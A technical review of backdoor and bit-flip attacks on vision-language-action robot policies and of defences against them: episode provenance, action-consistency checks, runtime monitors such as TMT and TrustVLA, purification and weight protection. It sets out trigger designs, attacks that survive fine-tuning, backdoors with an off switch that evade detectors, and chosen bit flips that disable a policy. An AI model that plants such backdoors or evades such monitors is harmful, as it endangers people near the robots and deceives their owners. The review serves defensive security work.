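A policy can learn to map a mark to one command much more easily than it can learn a whole task, but moving the mark to the centre of the image reduced this backdoor's success rate to 0.5%. On a real arm, where the trigger object's position in the image shifts with the camera view, the success rate was 20% when 4% of the data was poisoned.

Xu and colleagues also tried a trigger word without the mark. At the 0.31% poisoning rate, attack success averaged 31% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 53 points, which is consistent with the backdoor working in one run and failing in the other two. Li and colleagues describe DropVLA in their survey as requiring both image and text triggers, but Xu and colleagues found that attack success stayed at 100% when they removed the word.

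Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compare existing attacks on three policies and add BackdoorVLA, which aims at a complete task of the attacker's choice. Its poisoned episodes contain an extra object, an extra phrase in the instruction and the action sequence of a different task. They write the training objective as two averages:

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right]$$

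where $\mathcal{D}_c$ holds the clean and $\mathcal{D}_b$ the poisoned data. Read literally, this gives both sets equal weight, so at a poisoning rate of 4% each poisoned example counts 24 times as much as a clean one. An owner who samples evenly from the mixture gives the terms weights of 0.96 and 0.04. A perfectly flexible network would reach the same minimum either way, because the two terms concern different inputs. In a real network, the weights affect which behaviour prevails when the two conflict.

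BackdoorVLA's success rate averaged 58.4% but varied widely. On OpenVLA it ranged from 100% on the Object suite to 19.2% on Long. OpenVLA's average rose from 61% at a 2% poisoning rate to 75% at 4%, but raising the rate to 10% added little (76%). Success also began to fall when training went on too long. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose the number of training steps with this in mind, but an attacker who only contributed data could not do so. The phrase alone worked better than the object alone (67% against 46%), in contrast to DropVLA at low poisoning rates. On a real arm, BackdoorVLA reached 50% success.

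| Study | Intended outcome | Poisoned share | Tested on | Attack result | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | robot stays in one pose | 3 of 323 episodes | smolVLA, real arm | instructed task never completed | data, instruction |
| Guo and colleagues | task fails | 10% | five policies, real arm | 89.5–98.3% failure | data, starting posture |
| Xu and colleagues | gripper opens | 0.31% | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 98.7% | data, camera image |
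| Li, Zhao and colleagues | chosen task | 4% | three policies, LIBERO | 58.4% | data, training length, scene, instruction |
| Huang and colleagues | chosen task | 1% | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 86.4% | data, weights, training, scene |

### Poison with correct actions

All these attacks pair a trigger with a wrong action. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls such data dirty-label and notes that close inspection reveals the wrong label. In clean-label data, the attacker leaves every demonstrated action unchanged.

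Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested data poisoning in a simulated car race with five possible actions. They added a 3 × 3 pixel patch to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. In a comparison over ten training runs, the poisoned policy chose to accelerate on 96% of patched images, against 31% without poisoning. Its average reward in normal driving was 839, compared with 841 for the unpoisoned policy.

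The frequency argument only partly explains this. Every patched image has the label "accelerate", so the frequency is again 100%. But the data contain no patched image in which the right action was to steer, so the formula does not determine what the policy should do in that case. The network followed the patch, presumably because a bright square in a fixed place is easier to learn than the shape of the road.

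The damage depended heavily on when the patch appeared. Kalra and colleagues showed it in 100 frames of a rollout, picking moments when the policy was almost certain of an action other than accelerating, and the average reward fell from 833 to −4,732. Showing the patch in 100 frames chosen at random reduced the average reward only to 795.

This was a small image network, not a VLA policy, and a robot arm with continuous actions may be harder to attack this way. However, *CBV* (2026) presents clean-label backdoors for vision-language models. A physical trigger would make this kind of poison especially hard to find. An operator could plant one by leaving a particular object in view whenever they record a certain movement, while performing every task correctly and never editing a file.

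### Provenance and signatures

The first check should establish where each episode came from, because later checks depend on the files being the ones the contributor recorded. A provenance record names the contributor, the robot and the recording software, and stores a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. One hash should cover the images, joint state, actions and instruction together, because with separate hashes an attacker could combine a genuine video with a genuine instruction from another episode.

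The contributor signs a hash of each episode when recording it, and the training code rejects any episode that no longer matches its hash. This stops someone with access to the storage from reversing gripper commands later. If the owner also keeps a list of the episodes used in each training run, they can find which policies learned from a contributor who turns out to be malicious.

A valid signature does not show that the contributor was honest, so it offers no protection against dirty-label or clean-label poison present before signing. Limiting each contributor's share does not help much, since a 1% limit still allows five episodes in a set of 500.

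The problem grows with shared data. Bühler and Schutera describe a community collection for the LeRobot library with 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. At their 1% share, an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes, but the frequency argument suggests that far fewer might be enough. They also cite a finding that 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models across a wide range of sizes, but leave open whether the same is true of robot policies.

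### Reviewing new contributors' episodes

Random spot checks can easily miss so few poisoned episodes. If five of 500 episodes are poisoned and a reviewer looks at 50, the chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones is 59%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to look at about 225. If only one episode is poisoned, as with DropVLA, a 10% sample misses it nine times out of ten. It makes more sense to review everything from a new contributor until they have a track record, and then to sample.

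Reviewers also need to see more than the video. Apart from the small mark, the video in a DropVLA episode shows the robot carrying an object normally. The reversed gripper commands appear only in the action data. A State Backdoor episode starts from a posture that looks ordinary. Reviewers should see the commands plotted beside the images, and compare starting postures and unusual words in the instructions across a contributor's episodes. The poison used by Bühler and Schutera would be easy to spot this way, because it repeats one image and one action throughout the episode.

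Clean-label poisoning leaves the demonstrated actions correct, so a reviewer can't find it by looking for wrong actions. A reviewer might notice a crude patch, but an object that appears whenever the gripper opens looks like normal clutter, and no single episode reveals the pattern. Comparing which objects and actions occur together across episodes could reveal it, although unpoisoned data also contain many such coincidences.

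### Comparing actions, images and instructions

Software can check whether the parts of an episode agree. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a winning competition entry, built on π0.5, that accepted only successful demonstrations with consistent observations and actions. These rules were meant to improve the policy, but they are also useful for security.

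One check is to compare the recorded commands with the movement that followed. If the command is "open" but measurements show that the gripper stayed closed, something is wrong. This check should expose DropVLA's reversed commands. It should also expose State Backdoor's reversed actions and BackdoorVLA's substituted ones if the images and joint states still show the original movement.

The tolerance should apply to whole action chunks as well as to single steps. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) describes a backdoor that uses small, smooth changes which add up within a chunk. An error of 1 mm per step might pass as noise, but over 50 steps it moves the arm 5 cm.

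Some legitimate data fail this comparison because DAgger's expert labels and the noise-free targets of Zhang and colleagues differ from the recorded movement by design. Such episodes need a separate category with its own checks, or an attacker could get poisoned data past the filter by labelling it as corrective.

The other comparison is between the instruction and the result. Huang and colleagues ran their target demonstrations in the simulator and replayed the actions to validate them, so the commands match the movement. But the episodes still show a robot moving a cup when the instruction asks for a bowl. An attacker who wants to teach a different task through dirty-label episodes cannot avoid this mismatch. In simulation, code can check the final state against the instruction. For real recordings, a person or another model has to judge the result, which is hard when many results could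 satisfy a vague instruction such as "tidy the table".

Checking the instruction text alone is less reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to screen instructions for backdoor phrases while the robot was in use, but this reduced the BackdoorVLA attack's success rate on OpenVLA only from 75% to 55%.

Together, the two comparisons leave a dirty-label attacker few options. Edited commands no longer match the robot's movement, and if the robot performs the wrong task, the result does not match the instruction. But an episode in which the robot drops an object near the trigger, picks it up again and finishes the task would pass both comparisons. It would look like a recovery demonstration, which developers value. The competition team also built recovery demonstrations, but did not train on the actions that set up each failure. An owner who does the same with contributed episodes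 removes the harmful actions and keeps the recovery.

Clean-label episodes pass both comparisons, because the robot moves as commanded and completes the instructed task.

### Weighting and excluding suspect demonstrations

The last check uses training itself to decide which demonstrations to trust. An early version for behavioural cloning comes from Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*. Their method gives demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1 and solves

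$$\min_{w}\,\max_{\pi}\; -\sum_{d} w_d \sum_{s,a}\tilde p(s,d)\,\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),\qquad \sum_d w_d=M$$

Here $\tilde p(s,d)$ is how often state $s$ occurs in demonstration $d$, and $M$ is the number of demonstrations the engineer is willing to trust. The policy $\pi$ must also match the weighted demonstrations on a chosen set of features. Among the policies that do, the inner step picks the least certain one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. The outer step chooses weights that minimize this entropy. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy less certain, so the outer step lowers its weight, to zero if necessary.

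Hussein and colleagues tested the method with added bad demonstrations on two simple control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot. It kept its performance but failed once the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones. The tests covered only discrete actions and included no triggers.

In the example of 495 and five episodes, a trigger could prevent the method from removing the five poisoned ones. If the features do not register the cup, the five episodes look like a 1% disagreement, which adds 0.056 to the entropy, and the method can remove them. If the features do register it, all five episodes show the same behaviour when the cup is present, so they add no entropy and the method has no basis for excluding them. A feature set rich enough to learn the backdoor therefore also makes the poisoned episodes look consistent.

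Newer filters look for training examples that are unusual in the data or in a network's internal representations. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label poison, because the poisoned examples look statistically normal. Filters may also remove useful recoveries from robot data, because these are rare. Xu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to rare or nearly identical episodes that contain many safety-critical actions at critical moments, but they did not test this.

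Filtering also requires choosing how much data to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters image-text pairs before training, ranks examples by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to set this amount without knowing the poisoning rate. It also notes that filtering for quality differs from filtering for malicious influence. A clean-label poisoned episode may be an excellent demonstration of its task, in which case a filter that keeps the best demonstrations will keep it.

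Once the owner has found suspect episodes, they need to retrain the policy from weights that were never trained on those episodes. PatchSearch, an image-model defence described in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), takes this approach. It trains a first model on all the data, uses it to find and remove suspect images, and trains the final model on the rest. Continuing to train the poisoned policy on clean data is a poor substitute. When Huang and colleagues tried this for 5,000 steps, their backdoor's target success fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

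## Checking a trained policy for hidden triggers

A team that downloads a policy, or pays another firm to train one, usually does not see the demonstrations, so it cannot check them for poisoned examples. The supplier has more power than someone who only contributes data, because it chooses the loss function and which parts of the network to train.

### How BadVLA hides a trigger

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that separates learning the trigger from learning the task. The attacker begins by keeping a frozen copy $f_{\text{ref}}$ of the original network and training a second copy $f_\theta$ to minimise

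$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean input, $x_i'$ is the same input with the trigger added, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The function $f$ outputs internal features, not actions. The first term keeps the features of clean inputs where they were. The second term has a minus sign, so training moves the features of triggered inputs away from those of clean inputs. In the experiments, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features (1 means the same direction) fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

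The attacker then freezes the vision part and trains the rest with the ordinary behavioural-cloning loss on clean demonstrations, which contain no trigger and no wrong actions. The layers that produce actions therefore learn only from clean features. When the trigger appears, they receive the displaced features and output movements that training never constrained, and the errors build up over the rollout. The attack is untargeted because the attacker does not choose where the arm goes.

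The backdoored OpenVLA policies completed 93–100% of LIBERO rollouts without the trigger and 0–5% with it, whether the trigger was a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick. The policy with the pixel-block backdoor did slightly better than the original on the Spatial suite when the trigger was absent (96.7% against 95.0%).

Testing a policy on clean tasks does not reveal whether it has a backdoor, because an attacker would have trained it to behave normally on those inputs. Even ten thousand clean rollouts would only measure its normal success rate very precisely. A buyer could search for the trigger by placing unusual objects in the scene, but would have to guess the right one.

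Poor performance without the trigger can still be a warning sign. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used BadVLA to plant a backdoor in a π0.5 policy on a real arm. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy cleared a table of toy strawberries in 17 of 30 rollouts, compared with 26 of 30 for a clean policy. A buyer with no clean policy for comparison would probably have attributed the poor performance to ordinary training problems.

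### What the buyer's own fine-tuning removes

Buyers often fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own demonstrations. The demonstrations contain no triggered inputs, so fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only if training on clean inputs also changes the weights the backdoor depends on.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called INFUSE around this weakness. They fine-tuned clean policies on several datasets and measured how much each module's parameters changed. The vision encoder, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the module that reads the joint state. INFUSE trains the backdoor into the modules that change least and freezes the others.

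After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, the attack success rate was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable modules, 42.2% when the attacker had trained all modules, and 10.8% when the attacker had trained only the modules that fine-tuning changes most. This rate is the relative loss of task success when the trigger is present, reduced if the policy also gets worse without the trigger. INFUSE reached 85.9% on π0.5 and 79.8% on a real arm. The real-arm figure comes from a weak policy, which completed 28% of rollouts without the trigger and about 5% with it.

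Researchers disagree about how well the BadVLA backdoor survives fine-tuning. In *BadVLA*, fine-tuning a backdoored policy for other LIBERO suites left attack success at 71–100% on those suites, but Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 31.7% after clean fine-tuning. This may be because the two tests updated different parts of the network. Freezing the vision part during fine-tuning preserves the features that the backdoor shifted.

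Longer fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In the test by Huang and colleagues, most of the backdoor survived 5,000 steps of clean training, and about two thirds of the drop in target success came in the first 1,000 steps. Success on normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2% over the 5,000 steps, so part of the drop in target success probably came from the policy getting worse at everything.

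Editing the weights has given mixed results. Zhou and colleagues reset 20% of the modules and still measured 90.4% attack success for INFUSE. Fu and colleagues reset the 20% that had moved furthest from a clean base model. Attack success then averaged 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% on Spatial to 98.9% on Goal. They also pruned suspicious units, after which the policy failed all 500 clean rollouts on Spatial.

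### TMT: learning what clean activity looks like

Because the buyer cannot test for an unknown trigger in advance, newer detectors monitor the network while the robot works. The detector in *TMT* needs access to the policy's internal values and a set of rollouts known to be free of triggers. The buyer can record these rollouts with the suspect policy. The detector does not need the trigger or a clean copy of the policy.

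One part of TMT checks the tokens that enter the policy's main network. Let $X$ be the matrix of $N$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, and $c$ the average token from the previous query. A small network $f$ learns by flow matching: it receives mixtures $(1-t)X+t\epsilon$ of clean tokens and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and predicts $\epsilon-X$. During operation, TMT sets $t=0$, so $f$ receives $X$ itself. The noise averages zero, which makes $-X$ the best prediction, and the anomaly score is the squared error:

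$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

The right answer is also $-X$ for a triggered input, so this check relies on $f$ making larger errors on inputs unlike its training data.

The other part checks how the tokens change between layers. A second network learns to predict the change from each layer to the next in clean rollouts, and the score is its average error on the tokens it predicts worst. The first time the token check flags a rollout on a familiar task and the layer changes also look abnormal, TMT selects the pair of layers with the most abnormal change and monitors only that pair from then on.

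TMT uses clean rollouts to calibrate a threshold for each check and raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The main test used backdoored OpenVLA-OFT policies. It used clean rollouts from three tasks in LIBERO's Long suite for training and the other seven tasks for evaluation.

| Attack | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected by token check alone, new tasks | Detected when all tasks are familiar |
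|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GoBA (carries off a different object) | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| DropVLA (opens the gripper) | 73.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 100% |

TMT detected at least as many attacks as each of the ten baselines. For GoBA, the next-best detector caught 42.9% of triggered rollouts but falsely flagged the same share of clean ones. For DropVLA, the next-best detector caught 26% of triggered rollouts. The comparison was post hoc, so it may overstate TMT's advantage.

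The results for new tasks also apply only after an incident, because TMT needs one to select its pair of layers. Until then, it has only the token check, which caught almost no GoBA attacks on new tasks. A buyer who knows which tasks the robot will do should record clean rollouts of all of them.

An alarm can also come too late. For DropVLA on new tasks, it came an average of 5.7 queries after the trigger appeared, or about 45 actions at eight actions per query, whereas Xu and colleagues' gripper opened almost immediately. False alarms matter too, because triggers should be rare. If one rollout in 1,000 contains GoBA's trigger, the rates in the table give about 86 false alarms and an average of less than one real alarm per 1,000 rollouts.

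On a real robot arm running π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA attack on two new tasks without a false alarm. A general-purpose novelty detector called RND did equally well, so the test was probably easy.

### TrustVLA: covering the trigger

TrustVLA tries to let the robot finish its task. At each layer it uses the language model's output weights to convert a token's internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. With $V$ words and $E$ the sum of the exponentials of these scores, its uncertainty measure is

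$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

This is close to 0.5 when $E$ is small and approaches 0 as $E$ grows. In policies backdoored with BadVLA or INFUSE, the trigger made $u$ nearly uniform across the image in late layers. TrustVLA combines several statistics into one risk score, which rises when $u$ is unusually low, when $E$ is unusually large or when $u$ varies unusually across the image in the first layer.

If the score exceeds a threshold set on clean rollouts, TrustVLA looks for the cause:

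1. It finds image regions that receive more attention in late layers than on average across all layers.
2. It masks each candidate region, up to about 6% of the image, and recalculates the risk score.
3. If masking a region brings the score back to normal, it fills that region in to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.
4. If no region passes, the system falls back to a safe stop.

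In tests on OpenVLA, Fu and colleagues detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 INFUSE rollouts, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. The repair raised success with the trigger from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the suite and attack. Monitoring clean inputs added 6–21 ms to policy queries that took slightly more than 100 ms. On the real arm, the trigger had reduced success to 1 of 30 on each of two tasks. The repair raised it to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for stacking blocks, close to the backdoored policy's 17 and 28 without the trigger.

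BadVLA may be an unusually easy backdoor to detect this way because its loss, unlike those of GoBA and DropVLA, pushes triggered features far from clean ones. In the new-task comparison in *TMT*, TrustVLA caught all BadVLA attacks but only 18% of GoBA attacks and 0.4% of DropVLA attacks. In the GoBA test, it also raised false alarms on 51% of clean rollouts. A competing team adapted TrustVLA for this comparison, which may have weakened it. Still, its GoBA detection rate rose only to 18.6% when it had clean rollouts from every task.

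The repair also works only if the trigger is small and the robot doesn't need it for the task. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary features of the scene as triggers, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer. If the task is to put something in that drawer, covering it up prevents the robot from completing the task. Fu and colleagues exclude such triggers from their recovery claim and aim to stop the robot instead. They also tested TrustVLA against an attacker who trained the policy so that triggered inputs resembled clean ones inside the network. TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered rollouts in each of two settings, but both used BadVLA on one suite.

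### Purifying a policy whose trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor without a clean reference policy. The backdoored policy's behaviour on clean inputs is good, so a frozen copy can act as the teacher. The student starts from the same weights. The procedure runs two copies of a scene, one clean and one with the trigger. At each step the teacher sees the clean scene and both copies execute its action, which keeps them aligned. The student then minimises

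$$\mathcal{L}_P(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ the student, $\ell$ the instruction, $o$ the clean observation and $\tilde o$ the triggered one. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger were absent.

In a preliminary test on the Long suite, success with the trigger rose from at most 0.4% to 92.2–95.5% for BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA. Changes in success without the trigger ranged from −2.2 to +0.4 percentage points.

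The buyer must know the trigger and be able to reproduce it to construct $\tilde o$. If the buyer trains on clean observations alone, only the first term remains, and the student already satisfies it at the start, so the weights do not change. An alarm from TMT shows that a rollout looked abnormal but does not identify the object or word that caused it. If the trigger is visible, the region that TrustVLA masks could be a useful clue. A supplier could also have planted two triggers, and training against one does not guarantee that the other is removed.

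### Backdoors with an off switch

An investigator usually looks for a trigger by recreating the scene of an incident. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built backdoors that make this harder. Their self-suppressing version activates when the joint state is altered and the instruction contains a code word. A different code word keeps the robot behaving normally even when the joint state is altered. A multi-trigger version also requires a pattern in the camera image. In tests of this version, none of the six incomplete combinations of joint state, image and code word produced the attacker's action.

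The attacker poisons 20% of the demonstrations. Half of these pair the activating word with a failure action, and the other half pair the suppressing word with the normal action. Both halves have the same altered joint state, so the policy can fit the data only by using the word to tell them apart.

Isolation Forest learns the range of actions predicted for clean inputs and flags outliers. With smolVLA on two datasets, it detected 96–98% of triggered inputs for State Backdoor, but only 1–18% for these two versions. Its threshold allowed it to wrongly flag about 10% of clean inputs, so it could hardly distinguish these two versions' triggered inputs from clean ones.

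The off switch is probably not the reason, because a third version without one had a detection rate of 11% on a cube-sorting dataset. State Backdoor's actions lay 10 to 14 times further from normal than those of the self-suppressing version, which makes them easier to flag as outliers. Two other tests detected both suppressible versions on these datasets. One compared the distributions of clean and triggered actions, and the other checked whether the same triggered input produced the failure action again.

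The reported attack success of 63–71% is the share of 100 recorded frames for which the first predicted action came close to the failure action, not the share of rollouts that failed. For the self-suppressing version on cube sorting, it ranged from 44% to 83% depending on how close the two actions had to be to count as a match. On OpenVLA, attack success was 24–50%. The altered joint state must also reach the policy at every step, whatever the arm's real position, which suggests that the attacker needs access to the robot's internal data. The demonstration on a physical robot used scripted movements, not a poisoned policy.

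Syeda and Elmahallawy did not test TMT or TrustVLA, and the published tests of those detectors do not include a suppression-aware backdoor. TrustVLA's repair should fail against the self-suppressing version, which leaves no visible trigger to cover. In the multi-trigger version, the pattern spans the whole image, and TrustVLA can mask only 6% of it. TMT's layer check has a better chance because it does not depend on a visible trigger, but TMT's token check would first have to flag an incident.

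### Accept, purify, retrain or reject

A buyer who accepts the policy relies on runtime detection and on limiting what the robot can damage. This requires clean rollouts for every task, access to the network's internals and staff time for false alarms, and it adds some delay. Accepting the policy is reasonable for a weak arm sorting plastic blocks behind a barrier, where a missed trigger does little harm, but hard to justify for a robot that hands knives to people, because no detector described here reliably catches every kind of backdoor in time.

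Purification makes sense only after the buyer has identified a trigger. It requires matched rollouts and another training run, and it may slightly reduce normal performance. A deliberate trigger is strong evidence that the supplier is dishonest or that someone tampered with its work, so the buyer has reason to doubt the rest of the policy.

Retraining from a trusted base gives stronger protection because it discards the supplier's weights. The buyer pays for computing time and new demonstrations, and loses any skills that only the supplier's data provided. Fu and colleagues used 200 demonstrations per task to train their clean real-arm policy. The base must come from a trustworthy source, because INFUSE plants its backdoor in the modules that fine-tuning barely changes. Few buyers have enough robot data to train a base themselves.

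If the buyer has neither a trusted base nor enough demonstrations, and a hidden trigger could injure someone, the remaining choice is to reject the policy. The buyer then loses time and perhaps the purchase price. Switching to another supplier's weights solves the problem only if that supplier also provides the demonstrations and training code, so that the buyer can check the data and repeat the training.

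## Protecting the stored weights and the software around them

A buyer who has checked the data and repeated the training still has to keep the resulting policy unchanged. Memory faults can alter even a frozen policy's weights while the robot is working. An intruder can also take over the program that runs the policy without changing its weights.

### How a memory fault changes a weight

Ordinary memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory at high speed can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The program needs no permission to write to those rows, so software that shares a computer with the policy could alter the policy's weights. Researchers have produced such flips on graphics cards (GPUs), where large policies usually run.

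The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. INT8, a compressed format, stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale shared by one row of weights. If the largest weight in a row is 0.127, the scale is 0.001, and a weight of 0.005 is stored as 5. Flipping the sign bit turns 5 into −123, so the weight becomes −0.123. This change, 128 times the scale, is the largest that a single flip in a stored weight can cause.

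BF16, a common uncompressed format, has no such limit. It uses eight of its 16 bits for an exponent, and for weights smaller than 1 the highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$, so 0.01 becomes about $3.4\times10^{36}$.

An attacker who knows the weights can work out which bit flips matter. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to a weight, and a flip changes the weight by $\Delta w$, the objective changes by roughly $g\,\Delta w$. For most bits this product is close to zero. Random flips also change the robot's actions in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. If each flip has an effect of equal size, 300 random flips typically add up to about 17 times the effect of one ($\sqrt{300}$), whereas 300 chosen flips can all act in the same direction and add up to 300 times.

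### How few flips stop a robot

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging bits in INT8 policies. They edited the stored integers in software rather than flipping bits in physical memory, and assumed the computer had no effective error correction.

| Policy and action head | LIBERO suite | Success without flips | Chosen flips | Success after chosen flips | Success after random flips |
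|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, tokens | Spatial | 88% | 3 | 0% | 80% (300 flips) |
| OpenVLA, tokens | Long | 50% | 1 | 0% | not reported |
| π0, flow matching | Spatial | 70% | about 100 | 0% | about as before (300 flips) |
| π0, flow matching | Object | 86.7% | 100 | 3.3% | 70% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, flow matching | Spatial | 93.3% | 300 | 0% | 96.7% (300 flips) |

The attack needed two bit flips against OpenVLA on the Goal suite and five on Object. For OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, a single flip in the action head was enough. On recorded inputs, three chosen flips moved that policy's actions by 0.83, slightly more than the actions' usual size of 0.80, while 300 random flips moved them by about 0.004.

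Three bit flips moved the original OpenVLA's actions by 0.105 per step. These errors were large from the start, since the policy's usual action size is only 0.169 in the same units. Gao and colleagues instead call the change modest and attribute the failed rollouts to errors that compound over some 200 steps.

Bit flips in the stored weights can also be selective. In a test on recorded inputs, three flips inverted OpenVLA's gripper command on 99% of steps and barely changed the arm's movement. A robot with this fault would reach for a glass normally and then open its gripper when it should close it.

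### Why the action head matters

With a regression or token head, a damaged weight affects the action directly. A flow-matching head computes the action in ten steps, and later steps shrink an earlier error if the learned velocities bring neighbouring paths closer together.

Gao and colleagues derive how much this could help. If the paths converge at a rate of at least $\mu$, a small weight change affects the final action at most

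$$C(\mu)=\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

times as much as the corresponding bound without convergence. They also altered π0's starting noise and found that the resulting change in the action was 0.16 to 0.38 times as large. Treating these ratios as $e^{-\mu}$ gives a $C$ between 0.46 and 0.64. Convergence would then account for a factor of about two, while the flip counts differ by a factor of about 30. The estimate is rough, because the noise test does not establish the rate that the formula requires, and Gao and colleagues do not claim that convergence causes the difference. π0 also differs from OpenVLA in size, training and architecture, so its action head may not be the only reason.

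The higher bit-flip counts for flow-matching policies also depend on how well the attacker searches for bits to flip. An earlier search objective, which rewarded large actions in any direction, needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0. Rewarding a shift in one fixed direction reduced this to about 100, and a better search might reduce it further.

It is harder to judge whether an attacker could physically flip the chosen bits. Gao and colleagues cite a Rowhammer attack on a GPU that produced eight flips, more than the one to five needed against OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. But Rowhammer can only flip certain memory cells, which vary from chip to chip, so an attacker may be unable to flip the bits that matter. Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone could make 100 to 300 chosen flips.

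To test the effect of 100 flips on a real arm, a collaborator changed the weights of a π0.5 policy to the values that 100 chosen INT8 flips would have produced. The robot put a block in a bowl in 0 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 with the original weights and 16 of 20 after 100 random flips. The random flips were spread over the whole network, but 99 of the chosen flips were in the last layer, which outputs the actions. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of choosing specific bits from that of concentrating the flips in the last layer.

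### Protecting some or all of the weights

Gao and colleagues tested partial protection by making some weights unavailable to the attacker and repeating the search on the rest. Protecting only OpenVLA-OFT's action head, 2.3% of the weights, did not help, because the search then found three flips in an early layer of the language model that were enough to disrupt the actions. Protecting that layer as well raised the number of flips needed to 100.

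In rollouts of a policy with a token or regression head, protecting the early layer alone (3.1% of the weights) kept success at 80% after three bit flips and 60% after 100, compared with 90% without any flips. Protecting a random 3.0% of the weights left success at 10% after three flips. The same approach failed on π0, where the search found other damaging bits even when 14% of the action expert was protected.

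These results assume that the protection never fails, and an owner would have to run the same search on their own policy to find its sensitive layers. Protecting all the weights makes that search unnecessary. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes would add about 0.9 GB to an INT8 policy with seven billion parameters, plus the time to verify it. Many owners can accept this overhead. Error-correcting memory checks the weights in hardware, but it typically repairs only one wrong bit per block, so several flips in the same block can defeat it.

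A software check must reread the weights in GPU memory, because checking the file at start-up cannot reveal later bit flips. If π0 predicts twice a second and the software checks 1% of the weights at each prediction, a full pass takes 50 seconds. The software should therefore check known sensitive layers at every prediction. If a check fails, the robot should stop and reload its weights from a trusted file.

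### FlipVLA: a backdoor made of flips

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) planted a backdoor without any training. With 68 bit flips, it made policies fail when a red mug was in view and work normally otherwise.

The flips are in two connected layers with a function called GELU between them. Sixty flips adjust one channel of the first layer. The target is a value of at least 4.5 somewhere on the mug and at most −5 on the rest of the image. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged but brings large negative ones close to zero, so −5 becomes about −0.0000014. The other eight flips change a single weight in the next layer so that this channel disturbs the actions as much as possible. When there is no mug, the channel's output is close to zero, so the altered weight has almost no effect.

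On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with the mug in view fell from 97.2% to 9.9%, while its success rate in unaltered scenes stayed at about 98%. Across two policies and all four suites, success in unaltered scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Tests on normal tasks would therefore miss this backdoor, as they miss one learned in training, but checking a cryptographic hash of the weights in memory would reveal it.

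The other policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, has a flow-matching head, but Zhao and colleagues cut its success with the mug from 95% to 7.5% with only 68 bit flips. Attacks on flow-matching policies therefore don't always need the 100–300 flips that Gao and colleagues reported. That figure is for INT8 weights in the part of the network that generates actions, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed BF16 weights in the module that feeds into that part.

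Gao and colleagues also tried to build a triggered backdoor but failed, because 10 to 30 bit flips reduced success to zero even without the trigger. Their search allowed only one flip per weight, while FlipVLA can change several bits of the same BF16 weight, and BF16 permits much larger values than INT8. Zhao and colleagues did not test an INT8 version or produce their flips through real memory faults.

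Their control experiment seems to contradict the earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which found 300 random flips harmless. After 68 random flips, OpenVLA-OFT failed every rollout, with or without the mug. The number of flips cannot explain the difference, since the smaller number caused the failures.

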